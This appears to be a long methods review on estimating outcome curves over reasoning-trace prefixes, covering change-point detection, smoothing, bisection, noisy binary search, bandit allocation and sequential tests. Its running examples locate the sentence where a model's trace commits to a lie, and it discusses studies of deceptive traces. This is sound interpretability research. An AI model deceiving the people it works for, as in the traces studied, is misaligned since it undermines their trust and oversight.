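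PELT's exactness is more useful than its speed for a trace with a few hundred prefixes, because sampling takes so much longer than the analysis that speed hardly matters. The popular alternative, *binary segmentation*, finds the single best change point, splits the curve there and repeats the process on each part. It can miss a short rise followed by a fall. Suppose 20 prefixes have 20 continuations each, and the observed share of lies is 0.7 at two neighbouring prefixes in the middle and 0.3 at the other 18. No single change point improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, so binary segmentation stops at once. PELT considers both changes together and finds the rise and fall.

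Change-point detection can make a steady rise look like a series of abrupt changes if its model consists of flat segments. Such a model can only fit a slope as a series of steps, with a change point at each one. The model in *Forking Paths* lets each segment have its own slope, so a straight rise needs no change point. Before describing a change point as a decision, a researcher should check that a flat-segment model fits better than a sloping line.

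### How Forking Fast pools neighbouring prefixes

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues combined change-point detection with smoothing and tested how many samples this saves. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a small set of exam questions, and two models with 8 billion parameters. They cut the responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and those of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at every sentence. They drew 200 continuations for each likely next token and used the result as the reference curve. They then simulated smaller studies by using only 5 to 100 of the continuations and only some of the cuts.

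They measure error by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer probabilities. With two possible answers, it is the difference in the probability of either answer.

They first checked the noise on two questions with 1,000 continuations per candidate token, dividing the continuations into separate groups of equal size. If the continuations are independent draws, the distance between groups should be inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49, and the distances were within about 2% of those in a simulation of independent draws. Across all 100 questions, the slopes were between −0.46 and −0.48.

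This result is mainly evidence that the software worked, rather than evidence about language models, because continuations from a fixed prefix are independent by design. The noise would follow the same law even if the true probability jumped at every token. The evidence against such jumps comes from the curves with 1,000 continuations, which look smooth almost everywhere, and from the success of an estimator that assumes smoothness.

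That estimator has three steps.

1. PELT divides the trace into segments, using the counts of each answer.
2. Within each segment, the estimator adds up the counts from neighbouring prefixes, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. The weights follow a bell curve whose width is the *bandwidth*. No counts cross a change point.
3. Cross-validation chooses the settings: the penalty for a change point, the bandwidth, and whether PELT uses the log-likelihood or squared errors. With 20 continuations, for example, the program splits them into five groups of four, fits the curve to four of the groups and checks how well it predicts the fifth.

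The second step lets the curve change slowly within a segment. With a bandwidth of h prefixes, it reduces the noise in each estimate about as much as sampling 3.5h times as many continuations would. It also introduces bias. In the middle of a straight slope, the errors from higher and lower neighbours cancel, but next to a change point all the neighbours are on one side. If the curve rises by 0.01 per prefix and the bandwidth is 5, the estimate beside the change point is off by about 0.04.

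### How many samples smoothing saves

Bigelow and colleagues express the gain from smoothing as the factor by which the raw data would have to grow to match the smoothed estimate's accuracy.

| Spacing of cuts | 5 continuations | 30 continuations | 100 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (Llama) | 22.1× | 7.3× | 1.6× |
| Every 4th token (Llama) | 5.0× | 3.3× | 1.0× |
| Every sentence (DeepSeek) | 4.9× | 3.1× | 1.1× |

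With five continuations per prefix and a prefix at every fourth token, the smoothed curve is as accurate as an unsmoothed curve with 25 continuations per prefix. With 100 continuations, smoothing doesn't improve accuracy, because there is little noise left to remove and the bias from smoothing remains. Smoothing helps more when there is a prefix at every token than when prefixes are further apart, because each prefix has more close neighbours to pool samples with.

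Wider spacing and smoothing together can reduce the budget to an eighth with only a small increase in error. (The paper says "by 1/8", but the multipliers imply a reduction to 1/8.) For example, sampling 15 continuations at every fourth token requires an eighth as many continuations as sampling 30 at every token, as in *Forking Paths*.

The effect of spacing depends on whether the researcher smooths the data. On raw data, wider spacing gives better accuracy for the same number of generated tokens. Cutting half as often allows twice as many continuations at each cut, and drawing straight lines between these better estimates works well wherever the curve is smooth. Smoothing removes this advantage because accuracy then depends on the number of continuations per stretch of text. A window of W tokens contains W·m/d continuations, where m is the number of continuations at each cut and d is the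 spacing, so doubling both m and d leaves the total unchanged.

The multipliers are consistent with this. After smoothing, five continuations at every token are equivalent to about 110 raw ones, while thirty at every fourth token are equivalent to about 99, despite requiring 50% more continuations in total. The comparison is rough because each multiplier is relative to raw data at its own spacing.

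One argument for close spacing with few continuations at each cut is that a researcher can pool neighbouring prefixes afterwards, and try several window sizes, but can't tell where a jump occurred between two distant cuts. Close spacing means processing more prefixes, which takes little extra compute if the software caches them and a lot if it doesn't.

### Errors near sharp changes

Most of a typical curve is flat, so a method can do well on average while failing at the few places a study is about. Bigelow and colleagues therefore measured the error separately within ten tokens of each *fork*, a place where the reference curve changed by more than a set amount. With 30 continuations per cut, widening the spacing had a large effect on the error near forks.

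| Spacing | Error near forks |
|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.067 |
| 8 tokens | 0.094 |
| 16 tokens | 0.159 |
| 32 to 64 tokens | about 0.16 |

Part of this increase is noise, since a study with 16-token spacing also uses a quarter as many continuations. But noise alone would at most double the error at that sample size, and the error would keep rising as the spacing widened further. Instead, the error levels off at about 0.16. By then the cuts are too far apart to locate the fork at all, so wider spacing can't increase the error much.

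Smoothing helps least at the largest forks. It improved accuracy around forks of at least 0.10, but the benefit disappeared at a threshold of 0.15 (35 questions), and at 0.20 (21 questions) the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. A likely reason is that placing a change point even one or two tokens too early or too late mixes very different probabilities. The multipliers in the earlier table are therefore too optimistic for a study looking for large, sudden decisions. Such a study also needs smoothing less, since large jumps can be detected with few continuations.

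Removing one part of the estimator at a time showed which parts matter. Smoothing without change points kept 93% to 96% of the average gain but blurred the forks, which raised the error in one of the reasoning model's traces from 0.009 to 0.272. Using flat segments without the bell-curve weights raised the average error by only 0.002. Using fixed settings instead of cross-validated ones raised the error near large forks by 0.013. A researcher who wants something simpler could therefore use plain change-point detection and add up the counts in each segment, as in the parcel example, and lose little accuracy.

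They also found a fault in the Python library *ruptures*, which provides PELT. If a programmer does not define a custom cost function in the expected way, the library uses squared errors instead, without a warning, and can return a different number of segments. The choice of cost function made almost no difference to the final accuracy here, probably because cross-validation adjusted the penalty to suit it. It could make a considerable difference in a study that sets the penalty by hand.

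The estimator's own error bars are unusable. Its 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, and the paper recommends reporting only the point estimates. Intervals of this kind normally treat the change points and bandwidth as known, so they omit the uncertainty about both. Someone who needs an interval for a particular prefix can compute a Wilson interval from that prefix's own continuations, which will be wider but won't depend on neighbouring prefixes.

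It is also unclear how far the savings extend beyond this test. The continuations were short, and every outcome was an answer to a multiple-choice question. A trace of 100,000 tokens may have much longer flat stretches to pool, which would increase the savings, but it may also have more slow drift, which would make wide pooling riskier. Researchers can test this on their own data by drawing a few hundred continuations at some prefixes and checking how well the smoothed curve predicts their outcomes.

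### Curves that can only rise or fall

Another way to pool prefixes is *isotonic fitting*, which finds the curve closest to the data among all those that never fall (or, for a failed run, never rise). It replaces neighbouring estimates that are in the wrong order with their average, and repeats until none are left. In the parcel example, the counts 5 and 3 at cuts 2 and 3 both become 4, the 13 and 12 at cuts 6 and 7 both become 12.5, and the other counts stay the same. The method needs no bandwidth or penalty, and the curve may rise at any speed.

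Shen and colleagues used the fit to measure how concentrated a failure is, dividing the largest drop by the sum of all the drops. Noise adds false drops to that sum, so without the fit every failure would have looked like an erosion.

The assumption that a curve moves in one direction holds only for averages. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, prove that among traces that end in the correct answer, the average probability of success never falls from one token to the next. This follows from selecting traces by their ending, and it justifies an isotonic fit to an average over many such traces. But on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, only 15% to 45% of individual correct traces had a monotone curve, depending on the model.

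Those shares are probably too low. According to Ko and colleagues, a curve counted as monotone if it never dropped by more than 0.1 between consecutive steps. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 continuations per prefix. With that many, sampling error produces a drop of that size in about 6% of comparisons when the true probability is constant near 0.5. Over ten comparisons, nearly half of all flat curves would look non-monotone. However, Bachmann and colleagues also found sharp falls in 33% to 41% of correct traces for three of the six models, which small random fluctuations are unlikely to explain.

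The fit erases real recoveries. Suppose someone had measured the competition problem from earlier at just five points and got 0.69, 0.34, 0.44, 0.16 and 0.80. A curve that can't fall has to replace the first four values with their average, 0.41, and then rise to 0.80. This removes both drops and the moment when the model noticed its mistake, and makes it look as if the model made no progress until it had a sudden insight.

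Shen and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found a clear recovery in only 2 of their 47 curves. They counted only rises that went beyond the 95% intervals, and most of their early estimates came from eight continuations. With eight continuations, two intervals stop overlapping only when the number of successes rises by at least six, so smaller recoveries could have been common but not counted. If recoveries are possible, a change-point model is the safer choice because its segments can go up as well as down. If a study uses an isotonic fit, plotting the raw estimates beside it makes any large reversal visible. Sampling fresh continuations from the low point and the later high point can then show whether the reversal is real.

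## Placing samples adaptively

*Adaptive sampling* uses the first results to decide where to draw more continuations, whereas pooling gets more out of those already drawn. It helps when an outcome curve has long flat stretches, where a few samples are enough because every prefix has the same expected result. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues suggest choosing positions this way as a next step for their method.

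### Bisection

Suppose a trace of 64 sentences ends in a lie. Sentence 41 raises the probability of the lie from 0.1 to 0.9, and no other sentence changes it. A full sweep samples at 64 cuts, from just after the prompt to just after sentence 63. *Bisection*, or binary search, tests the middle of the trace, keeps the half that must contain the change, and repeats.

| Cut tested | Outcome probability | Sentences that could contain the change |
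|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1 | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | 0.9 | 33 to 48 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 41 to 48 |
| 44 | 0.9 | 41 to 44 |
| 42 | 0.9 | 41 and 42 |
| 41 | 0.9 | 41 |

Six cuts are enough because six halvings reduce 64 sentences to one. With 50 continuations per cut, the search needs 300 continuations instead of 3,200. The number of generated tokens also falls by a factor of about 11, averaged over all the places where the change could be.

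The saving grows with the length of the trace, because doubling the length adds only one cut. For one cut in every d tokens,

generated tokens ≈ m·(L/2)·log₂(L/d).

The 100,000-token trace from the section on cost has 5,000 sentences, so bisection needs 13 cuts. With 100 continuations per cut, that is about 65 million generated tokens, or $650 at the invented prices. Cutting at every sentence would cost $250,000, and the much less precise version with 20 cuts would cost $1,000.

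All of this depends on the trace having a single abrupt change. If the probability rises steadily, bisection still returns a single sentence, the one where the probability passes 0.5, even though that sentence contributed no more to the rise than its neighbours.

### How Merrill and Srivastava search a trace

Merrill and Srivastava combined bisection with a second stage that searches for large jumps. Their procedure for a deceptive trace has three steps and uses 50 continuations at every prefix tested.

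1. A binary search looks for the earliest prefix from which more than half of the continuations are deceptive.
2. The program puts all the prefixes tested so far in order and finds the two neighbours with the largest rise between them.
3. It tests the prefix midway between those two, then returns to step 2. It does this eight times.

The number of repetitions is fixed because the observed jumps are noisy, so stopping the search when they look small would be unreliable.

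The second stage matters because the sentence at which a curve passes 0.5 need not be the one with the largest jump. Suppose the probability of a lie in a 64-sentence trace rises from 0.15 to 0.45 at sentence 20, to 0.60 at sentence 41 and to 0.95 at sentence 54. Binary search finds sentence 41, the smallest of the three jumps. If the two ends of the trace count as tested, the largest rise between neighbours is now the one from cut 48 to the end. Testing cuts 56, 52, 54 and 53 traces most of it to sentence 54. The next largest rise is between the prompt and cut 32, and the remaining four tests (16, 24, 20 and 18) narrow it down to sentence 19 or 20. (Two neighbouring cuts have no midpoint, so the search presumably moves on to the next largest rise when it reaches them.)

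Binary search takes five or six tests on traces of this length, so the procedure should test about 14 prefixes. The published averages agree.

| Model | Sentences per trace | Prefixes tested | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.3 | 14.6 | 3.0× |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.1 | 14.6 | 4.5× |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.6 | 14.9 | 4.7× |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.1 | 14.2 | 3.1× |

Across the corpus, the search tested 26% of the sentences, a reduction by a factor of 3.8. If continuations from the skipped prefixes had taken as much GPU time on average as those from the tested ones, a full sweep would have taken the 24 GPUs about 23 weeks instead of six. The factor ranges from 1.8 for GPT-OSS-20B's short car-sales traces to 6.6 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B's long card-game traces, because the eight refinements take the same number of tests regardless of trace length.

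Merrill and Srivastava don't appear to have compared the search with a full sweep, so it's unclear how often it misses the largest jump. They already have the data for a first check, because their test of the sampling budget covered every sentence of 100 short traces. Running the search on those stored results, and showing it each result only when it requests it, would measure how often it finds the largest jump without generating new continuations. Short traces are an easy test, though, because the search covers a large share of their sentences.

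### Earlier searches in process supervision

Searching a trace by bisection comes from *process supervision*, which trains a model to judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This training requires a label for every step, and early automatic methods got the labels by sampling continuations after each one.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which uses less compute, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They reasoned that labels up to the first error are enough, so the method searches for that error. It cuts a wrong solution in the middle and samples eight continuations of the first half. If at least one reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If all eight fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this until the remaining piece is shorter than one sixteenth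 of an average solution, which takes about four cuts.

With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Bisection can't account for most of that difference, because testing four cuts instead of 16 reduces the work only fourfold. OmegaPRM also stores its continuations and starts new searches from them, and the comparison counts data points rather than errors found.

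Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives, but both occur. If each continuation from a prefix has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the search then looks for the error too early in the trace. If a model makes a mistake and later corrects it, a continuation can succeed after the error, and the search looks too late. Luo and colleagues removed very easy and very hard questions to reduce this noise, and they acknowledge that some remains. Training can tolerate it because random errors partly cancel out over 1.5 million labels, but they don't cancel out in a study of one particular trace.

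Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a related method, *pivotal token search*, which looks for jumps instead of a first error. The program estimates the probability of success at both ends of a segment. If the two differ by less than a chosen threshold, it leaves the segment alone. Otherwise it splits the segment and does the same with both halves, until only single tokens are left. The developers then trained phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the chance of success over tokens that lowered it. They used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because large jumps are rare on very easy and very hard ones. (The limit of p(0)·(1−p(0)) on the squared jumps implies the same.)

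This method searches both halves, so it can find several jumps in one trace. The report says the search is guaranteed to find all of them only if the probability moves almost entirely in one direction. The report's example, a maths solution by GPT-4o with 529 continuations after each token, doesn't meet that condition. The solution starts with a 31% chance of success, the word "negative" makes success likely, and a later token puts it at risk again. The report's claim that the search finds only pivotal tokens is true only of exact probabilities, because noise in estimates can push other tokens over the threshold.

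### When an early answer is wrong

Bisection never returns to a half that it has ruled out. Suppose sentence 41 raises the probability of a lie from 0.4 to 0.9, and a researcher draws ten continuations per cut. At cut 32 the true probability is 0.4, but there is a 17% chance that six or more of the ten contain a lie. If that happens, the search moves to the first 32 sentences. It tests cuts 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31, correctly finds a low probability at each, and places the change at sentence 32. One wrong answer out of six has made the result nine sentences too early and left the researcher with no data from the part of the trace where the change happened.

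In this example the whole search succeeds 69% of the time with ten continuations per cut and 89% with 50. For a search over six cuts to succeed 95% of the time, each answer has to be right about 99% of the time. The simplest way to get there is to draw more continuations at every cut.

In the 1974 version of *noisy binary search* by Burnashev and Zigangirov, every sentence starts with the same weight, here 1/64, which stands for the probability that the change happened there. The program finds the cut that divides the total weight roughly in half and draws a single continuation from it. If the probability of a lie is 0.5−ε before the change and 0.5+ε after it, a lie is evidence that the change came before the cut. The program then multiplies the weights of the earlier sentences by 1+2ε and those of the later ones by 1−2ε, or the reverse if there is no lie, and repeats the process from the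 new middle. A misleading continuation lowers the weight of the right sentence but doesn't remove it, so later samples can correct the search. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) traces the method to work on sending messages over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrived.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give the average number of samples this takes:

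[log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1+2ε)/(1−2ε))] / C.

Here n is the number of possible positions and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong result. The information in one sample, in bits, is C = 1−H(0.5−ε), where H(x) = −x·log₂x − (1−x)·log₂(1−x). The table applies the formula to 64 sentences with δ = 0.05 and compares the result with plain bisection that repeats each test often enough.

| Probability before and after | Bisection with repetition | Noisy binary search (average) |
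|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | about 200 | 97 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | about 840 | 375 |

For a change from 0.1 to 0.9, five continuations per cut are enough, far fewer than the 50 used in the first example. Noisy binary search saves more than half the samples when the change is small.

The formula requires the probabilities on both sides to be known and constant, which they rarely are in a real trace. In 2007 Karp and Kleinberg studied the harder case in which the probabilities are unknown and are only assumed not to fall along the list. The aim is to find any position where the curve comes within ε of a target or crosses it. They showed that this takes a number of samples proportional to log(n)/ε², and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

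The constant factor matters a great deal. According to Gretta and Price, the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms would beat plain repetition only on lists with more than about 10^(10^11) positions. In a test with 1,000 positions and ε = 0.1, Karp and Kleinberg's other algorithm needed more than 2.9 million samples, while the remaining methods needed fewer than 6,000. Gretta and Price's own algorithm beats repetition on lists of about 1,000 positions or more, and uses 2.3 times fewer samples at a billion positions. So for a trace with 64 sentences and unknown probabilities, repeating each test is a good choice. The newer algorithm might help a little in a token-level search or on a very long agent trace.

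Adaptive searches are harder to run in parallel than full sweeps, a drawback that sample counts don't measure. All 64 cuts of a full sweep can run at the same time, but each step of a search has to wait for the previous one. Drawing one continuation at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, so researchers can draw small batches or search many traces in parallel.

### A curve that crosses more than once

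More samples don't help if the search method doesn't suit the shape of the curve. Suppose a model begins to plan a lie at sentence 12, abandons the plan at sentence 26 and returns to it at sentence 50.

| Sentences kept | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 0.2 |
| 12 to 25 | 0.8 |
| 26 to 49 | 0.2 |
| 50 to 63 | 0.9 |

Bisection tests cut 32, finds a low probability of the lie and discards the first half. It then tests cuts 48, 56, 52, 50 and 49 and returns sentence 50. It correctly classifies every cut it tests as above or below 0.5, but it misses the earliest cut above 0.5, which is cut 12. The researcher would not learn that the lie had become likely at sentence 12 and unlikely again at sentence 26. If the probability had fallen at sentence 33 instead of 26, it would still have been high at cut 32, and the same search would have returned sentence 12.

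Both methods that look for jumps can miss changes that cancel out between two sampled points. The probability is 0.2 at both the prompt and cut 32, so pivotal token search does not subdivide the segment between them. Merrill and Srivastava's method refines where the observed rise is largest, so it would reach that segment late, if at all.

Such curves seem to be common, at least in mathematics, because Bachmann and colleagues found sharp falls in many correct traces. Bulut objects to binary-search labelling on related grounds, because many prefixes have success rates that stay in the middle of the range, and a single crossing from good to bad describes these poorly.

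Sampling an even grid of cuts before the search removes most of the risk of missing a change. In the example, seven cuts, one every eight sentences, give 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, which shows all three changes. Three more cuts within each of the three intervals locate the sentences exactly. The total is 16 cuts, or 17 with the prompt, instead of 64. The grid can still miss an episode that begins and ends between two cuts, so its spacing should be no wider than the shortest episode that matters to the study. Shen and colleagues start from a similar grid in their work on coding agents.

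### Dividing samples among cuts

So far each cut has received the same number of continuations. *From Static to Dynamic*, a 2025 paper on process supervision, calls such fixed schemes an efficiency bottleneck. The best way to divide continuations among the cuts depends on what the study is meant to estimate.

If the aim is to estimate the level at every cut, the researcher wants the smallest total variance for a given budget. Let c(k) be the cost of one continuation from cut k, which is mainly the amount of text left to write. An extra continuation at that cut reduces the variance by about p(k)(1−p(k))/m(k)². In the best division, the reduction per unit of cost is equal everywhere, since otherwise moving some of the budget would help. This gives

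m(k) proportional to √(p(k)(1−p(k))/c(k)).

A cut with 10,000 tokens left should get three times as many continuations as one with 90,000 left if both have the same probability p. If both have the same number of tokens left, a cut at p = 0.5 should get 2.3 times as many continuations as one at p = 0.95.

The rule's gain over an equal division is often small because of the square root. In the parcel example, the rule would achieve the same total variance with 7% less text. It helps more when much of the curve lies close to 0 or 1. If half the cuts have a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.01, and samples from every cut use the same amount of text, the rule needs 31% less text.

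The researcher doesn't know p(k) in advance, so the rule needs a pilot. If it uses the raw pilot estimates and all ten pilot continuations from a cut are honest, p̂(1−p̂) is zero and the cut gets no further samples, even though its true probability could be 0.2. Adding half a success and half a failure to each cut's counts avoids this.

The rule is of little use for finding a jump, because it would put many samples into a long flat stretch at 0.5, where every estimate is noisy but the true value doesn't change. Researchers can instead borrow from work on *multi-armed bandits*, the problem of how a gambler should divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. One approach, successive elimination, gives every option a few samples, drops the least promising and divides the next round among the rest.

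Take a trace with 64 cuts and one jump, from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Round | Boundaries still in the search | Cuts (at most) | New continuations per cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 64 | 8 | 512 |
| 2 | 16 with the largest observed rises | 32 | 16 | 512 |
| 3 | 4 with the largest observed rises | 8 | 64 | 512 |

The last four boundaries have 88 continuations on each side, so the standard error of a jump is 0.06. Dividing the same 1,536 continuations equally would give 24 per cut and a standard error of 0.12. The main risk is discarding a real jump in the first round, where the standard error is 0.2. A jump of 0.6 misses the top 16 about 1% of the time, but a jump of 0.2 misses it 37% of the time. Studies of smaller jumps therefore need a larger first round. The method has to sample every cut at least a few times because, unlike bisection, it makes no assumption about the shape of the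 curve.

Other rules add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's score and always sample the option with the highest total. An interval with few samples can then be sampled again even if its first results were unimpressive. OmegaPRM uses such a rule to choose which stored solution to search next, and its bonus shrinks as the program returns to the same starting point. Merrill and Srivastava's refinement has no such bonus and always follows the largest observed rise, so an unlucky estimate at one prefix can send several of the eight tests to the wrong place.

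### Confirming the result with fresh samples

Adaptive searches exaggerate jumps for the same reason that picking the largest of many jumps does. Binary search also exaggerates them because it is designed to end between a prefix with an estimate of at most 0.5 and a neighbour with an estimate above 0.5. If the true probability is 0.5 throughout the trace and each cut gets 50 continuations, the search will still almost always return a sentence with an apparent rise, and that rise will average 0.11. Refinements that look for the largest rise would then tend to find bigger ones.

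Rules that vary the number of samples can also bias the estimated probability at a single cut. Suppose a researcher draws four continuations, stops if fewer than two contain a lie, and otherwise draws 16 more. If the true probability is 0.5, the estimate averages 0.43. Cuts that start with too few lies by chance keep their low estimates because they get no more samples, while further draws correct the cuts that start with too many. The bias comes entirely from the decision to stop, since each continuation is a fair draw.

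Sampling fresh continuations from both sides of the chosen boundary removes these biases too, as long as the researcher fixes their number beforehand. It would also reveal mistakes like the earlier one, where a misleading result at cut 32 sent the search to the wrong half. Fresh samples from cuts 31 and 32 would both give about 0.4, so the researcher would know to search again.

Pooling the new samples with the old ones weakens the check. Bulut counted a prefix as a possible breakthrough if at least three of four continuations solved the problem. A prefix with a true success rate of only 0.5 passes that test 31% of the time. For candidates at the last position tested, Bulut drew four more continuations and required at least six successes in all eight. This confirmed 13 of one model's 16 candidates and rejected the other model's only candidate. But if a prefix with a true rate of 0.5 has passed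 the first test, it passes the combined test 39% of the time, because its earlier successes still count. Requiring three successes among the four new continuations alone would lower that to 31%, and a larger fresh sample would lower it much further.

A confirmation sample at the boundary can't reveal changes elsewhere in the trace. In the example with three crossings, new continuations from cuts 49 and 50 would confirm a real jump of 0.7 but wouldn't show the earlier plan to lie. If the search didn't begin with a grid, the researcher can use part of the confirmation budget to sample the longest stretch the search skipped. Twenty continuations from cut 16 would show that the probability was already near 0.8, well before the point where the search placed the decision.

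## Stopping samples, continuations and traces early

If the first eight continuations from a prefix all contain a lie, 42 more will hardly change the conclusion that a lie is likely from that prefix. Researchers can save computation by stopping sampling at such a prefix, ending a continuation before it finishes, or abandoning a trace when more sampling would add little information. Each of these can distort the results, and correcting the distortion takes some of the computation saved.

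### Checking after every continuation

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a lie is more likely than not from some prefix. They compute a 95% Wilson interval after each continuation and stop as soon as it excludes 0.5. If the true probability is exactly 0.5, an interval computed only once, after 20 continuations, wrongly excludes it about 4% of the time. If the researcher checks after each of the 20, the chance of wrongly excluding it at some point rises to 22%. The interval already excludes 0.5 if the first four continuations have the same outcome, which happens by chance one time in eight.

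Each check is another chance of a false positive, as in a search over many boundaries. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed that when doctors repeatedly test accumulating results at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 37% with 100, and approaches certainty if the testing never ends. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a leaderboard for poker agents on which an evaluator keeps checking an ordinary interval and stops at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, 61% of the entries produced a false positive.

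If a researcher checks the results only a few times, a stricter test at each check can control the overall error rate. Pocock calculated that this rate is 5% if five equally spaced tests each use a significance level of 1.58%, or if ten each use 1.06%. A researcher could draw up to 50 continuations in five batches of ten and test at the 1.58% level after each batch.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) favours a Bayesian approach because a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. That is correct for someone who accepts the prior, but the approach doesn't prevent false alarms at prefixes where p is 0.5, since a Bayesian interval checked after every draw will also eventually exclude 0.5. Stopping when the interval is narrow enough, instead of when it excludes a particular value, distorts the results less. Some distortion remains because intervals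 are narrower when the estimate happens to fall near 0 or 1.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for factory inspections, which permits a check after every item. The test compares two values of p that the researcher chooses in advance, here 0.2 and 0.8. It tracks how many times more probable the results are under 0.8 than under 0.2. Each lie multiplies this ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each honest continuation divides it by 4. For an error rate of 5% in both directions, sampling stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls to 1/19.

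Two more lies than honest continuations give a ratio of 16, which is below the required 19, and three more give 64. The test therefore stops when the two counts differ by three. Because 64 is well above 19, the error rate is only 1/65, or 1.5%. If p is 0.2 or 0.8, the test takes 4.8 continuations on average, whereas a majority vote in a fixed sample needs 11 to be at least as reliable. About half the time, the first three continuations agree and the test ends there. Only 2.5% of tests need more than 11.

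In a bisection over six cuts whose probabilities are all 0.2 or 0.8, the test needs about 29 continuations instead of 66, and the whole search succeeds 91% of the time. The continuations can also be run in parallel batches. In *ConSol*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) used Wald's test to decide how many times to ask a model the same question. Before each round, they calculated the smallest number of samples that could end the test and drew those in parallel, which takes no more samples than drawing one at a time. Here that means three continuations first, then two more if the count is 2 to 1.

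The cost rises quickly as the two values approach 0.5.

| Values to distinguish | Stop at a difference of | Average if one of them is true | Average if p = 0.5 | Fixed sample of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 4 | 9.3 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 8 | 37 | 64 | 76 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 15 | 136 | 225 | 278 |

If p is 0.5, the test of 0.2 against 0.8 takes nearly twice as long as it does at either of those values, and it is equally likely to favor either one. At p = 0.6, it favors 0.8 in 77% of cases, so a result in favor of 0.8 means only that p is probably on the high side. To test for a point of no return, the researcher could compare 0.80 with 0.95. Deciding in favor of 0.95 takes 18 lies in a row or a longer mixed sequence. In the parcel example, the 19 lies in 20 continuations from cut 8 give a likelihood ratio of only 6.6, well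 below the required 19.

When Wald's test stops sampling, the proportion of lies is a biased estimate of p, as it is with other rules that vary the number of samples. If p is 0.8, the proportion averages 0.87. The test is therefore useful for guiding a search but not for drawing an outcome curve.

The error rates hold only if the two values don't depend on the data. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the guarantee fails when a program sets the values from the first few samples, or switches to testing a different answer because that answer is now ahead. A resampling study would have the same problem if the researcher picked two values that seemed to fit after looking at ten continuations.

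### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each sample, that all contain the true value in 95% of experiments. The researcher can check as often as they like, stop for any reason and still report the current interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that these intervals can be less than twice as wide as those for a sample size fixed in advance, over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

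Gandy, Hahn and Ding (2017), in *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets*, describe a simple version for yes/no outcomes. After X lies in m continuations, it keeps every value of p for which

(m+1) × (probability of exactly X lies in m draws) > 0.05.

The table compares it with a Wilson interval when half of the continuations contain a lie.

| m | Wilson interval | Confidence sequence |
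|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

A confidence sequence needs about 300 continuations to match the precision of a fixed sample of 100, so it is a poor choice for a researcher who wants the same precision at every prefix. It saves samples when the question is whether p is above or below some value and p is far from that value at most prefixes. It excludes 0.5 after eight lies in a row, whereas the ordinary interval misleadingly excludes it after four.

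Betting is one way to explain why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose a gambler starts with one euro and bets on a lie each time, at odds that would be fair if p were 0.5. If p is 0.5 or less, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that their money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however long they play. A twentyfold gain is therefore good evidence that p is above 0.5, whenever it happens. A gambler who stakes 60% of their money each time reaches that gain after seven lies in a row.

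Singh and Chowdhury use bets of this kind and show that, for a small permitted error α, the number of samples grows roughly as ln(1/α)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and 0.5. For α = 0.05, this gives about 8 continuations at p = 0.9, 150 at p = 0.6, 600 at p = 0.55 and 15,000 at p = 0.51.

At p = 0.5 the sampling may never end. Gandy and colleagues prove that no method that must place p on one side of a sharp threshold can both limit its error rate and keep its average number of samples finite for every p. They solve this by also allowing a range that overlaps both sides of the threshold. If the permitted answers are "below 0.5", "above 0.5" and "between 0.4 and 0.6", the confidence sequence above always reaches one of them within about 1,250 continuations, and much sooner when p is far from 0.5.

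### Ending a continuation before it is finished

Software can stop a continuation early without changing the estimate if nothing that follows could change the continuation's label. For example, when the outcome is "the reply contains a lie", it can stop at the first lie. The only loss is text that someone might have wanted for another purpose. The rule doesn't work when the label depends on the final answer, because the model can revise that answer until the end.

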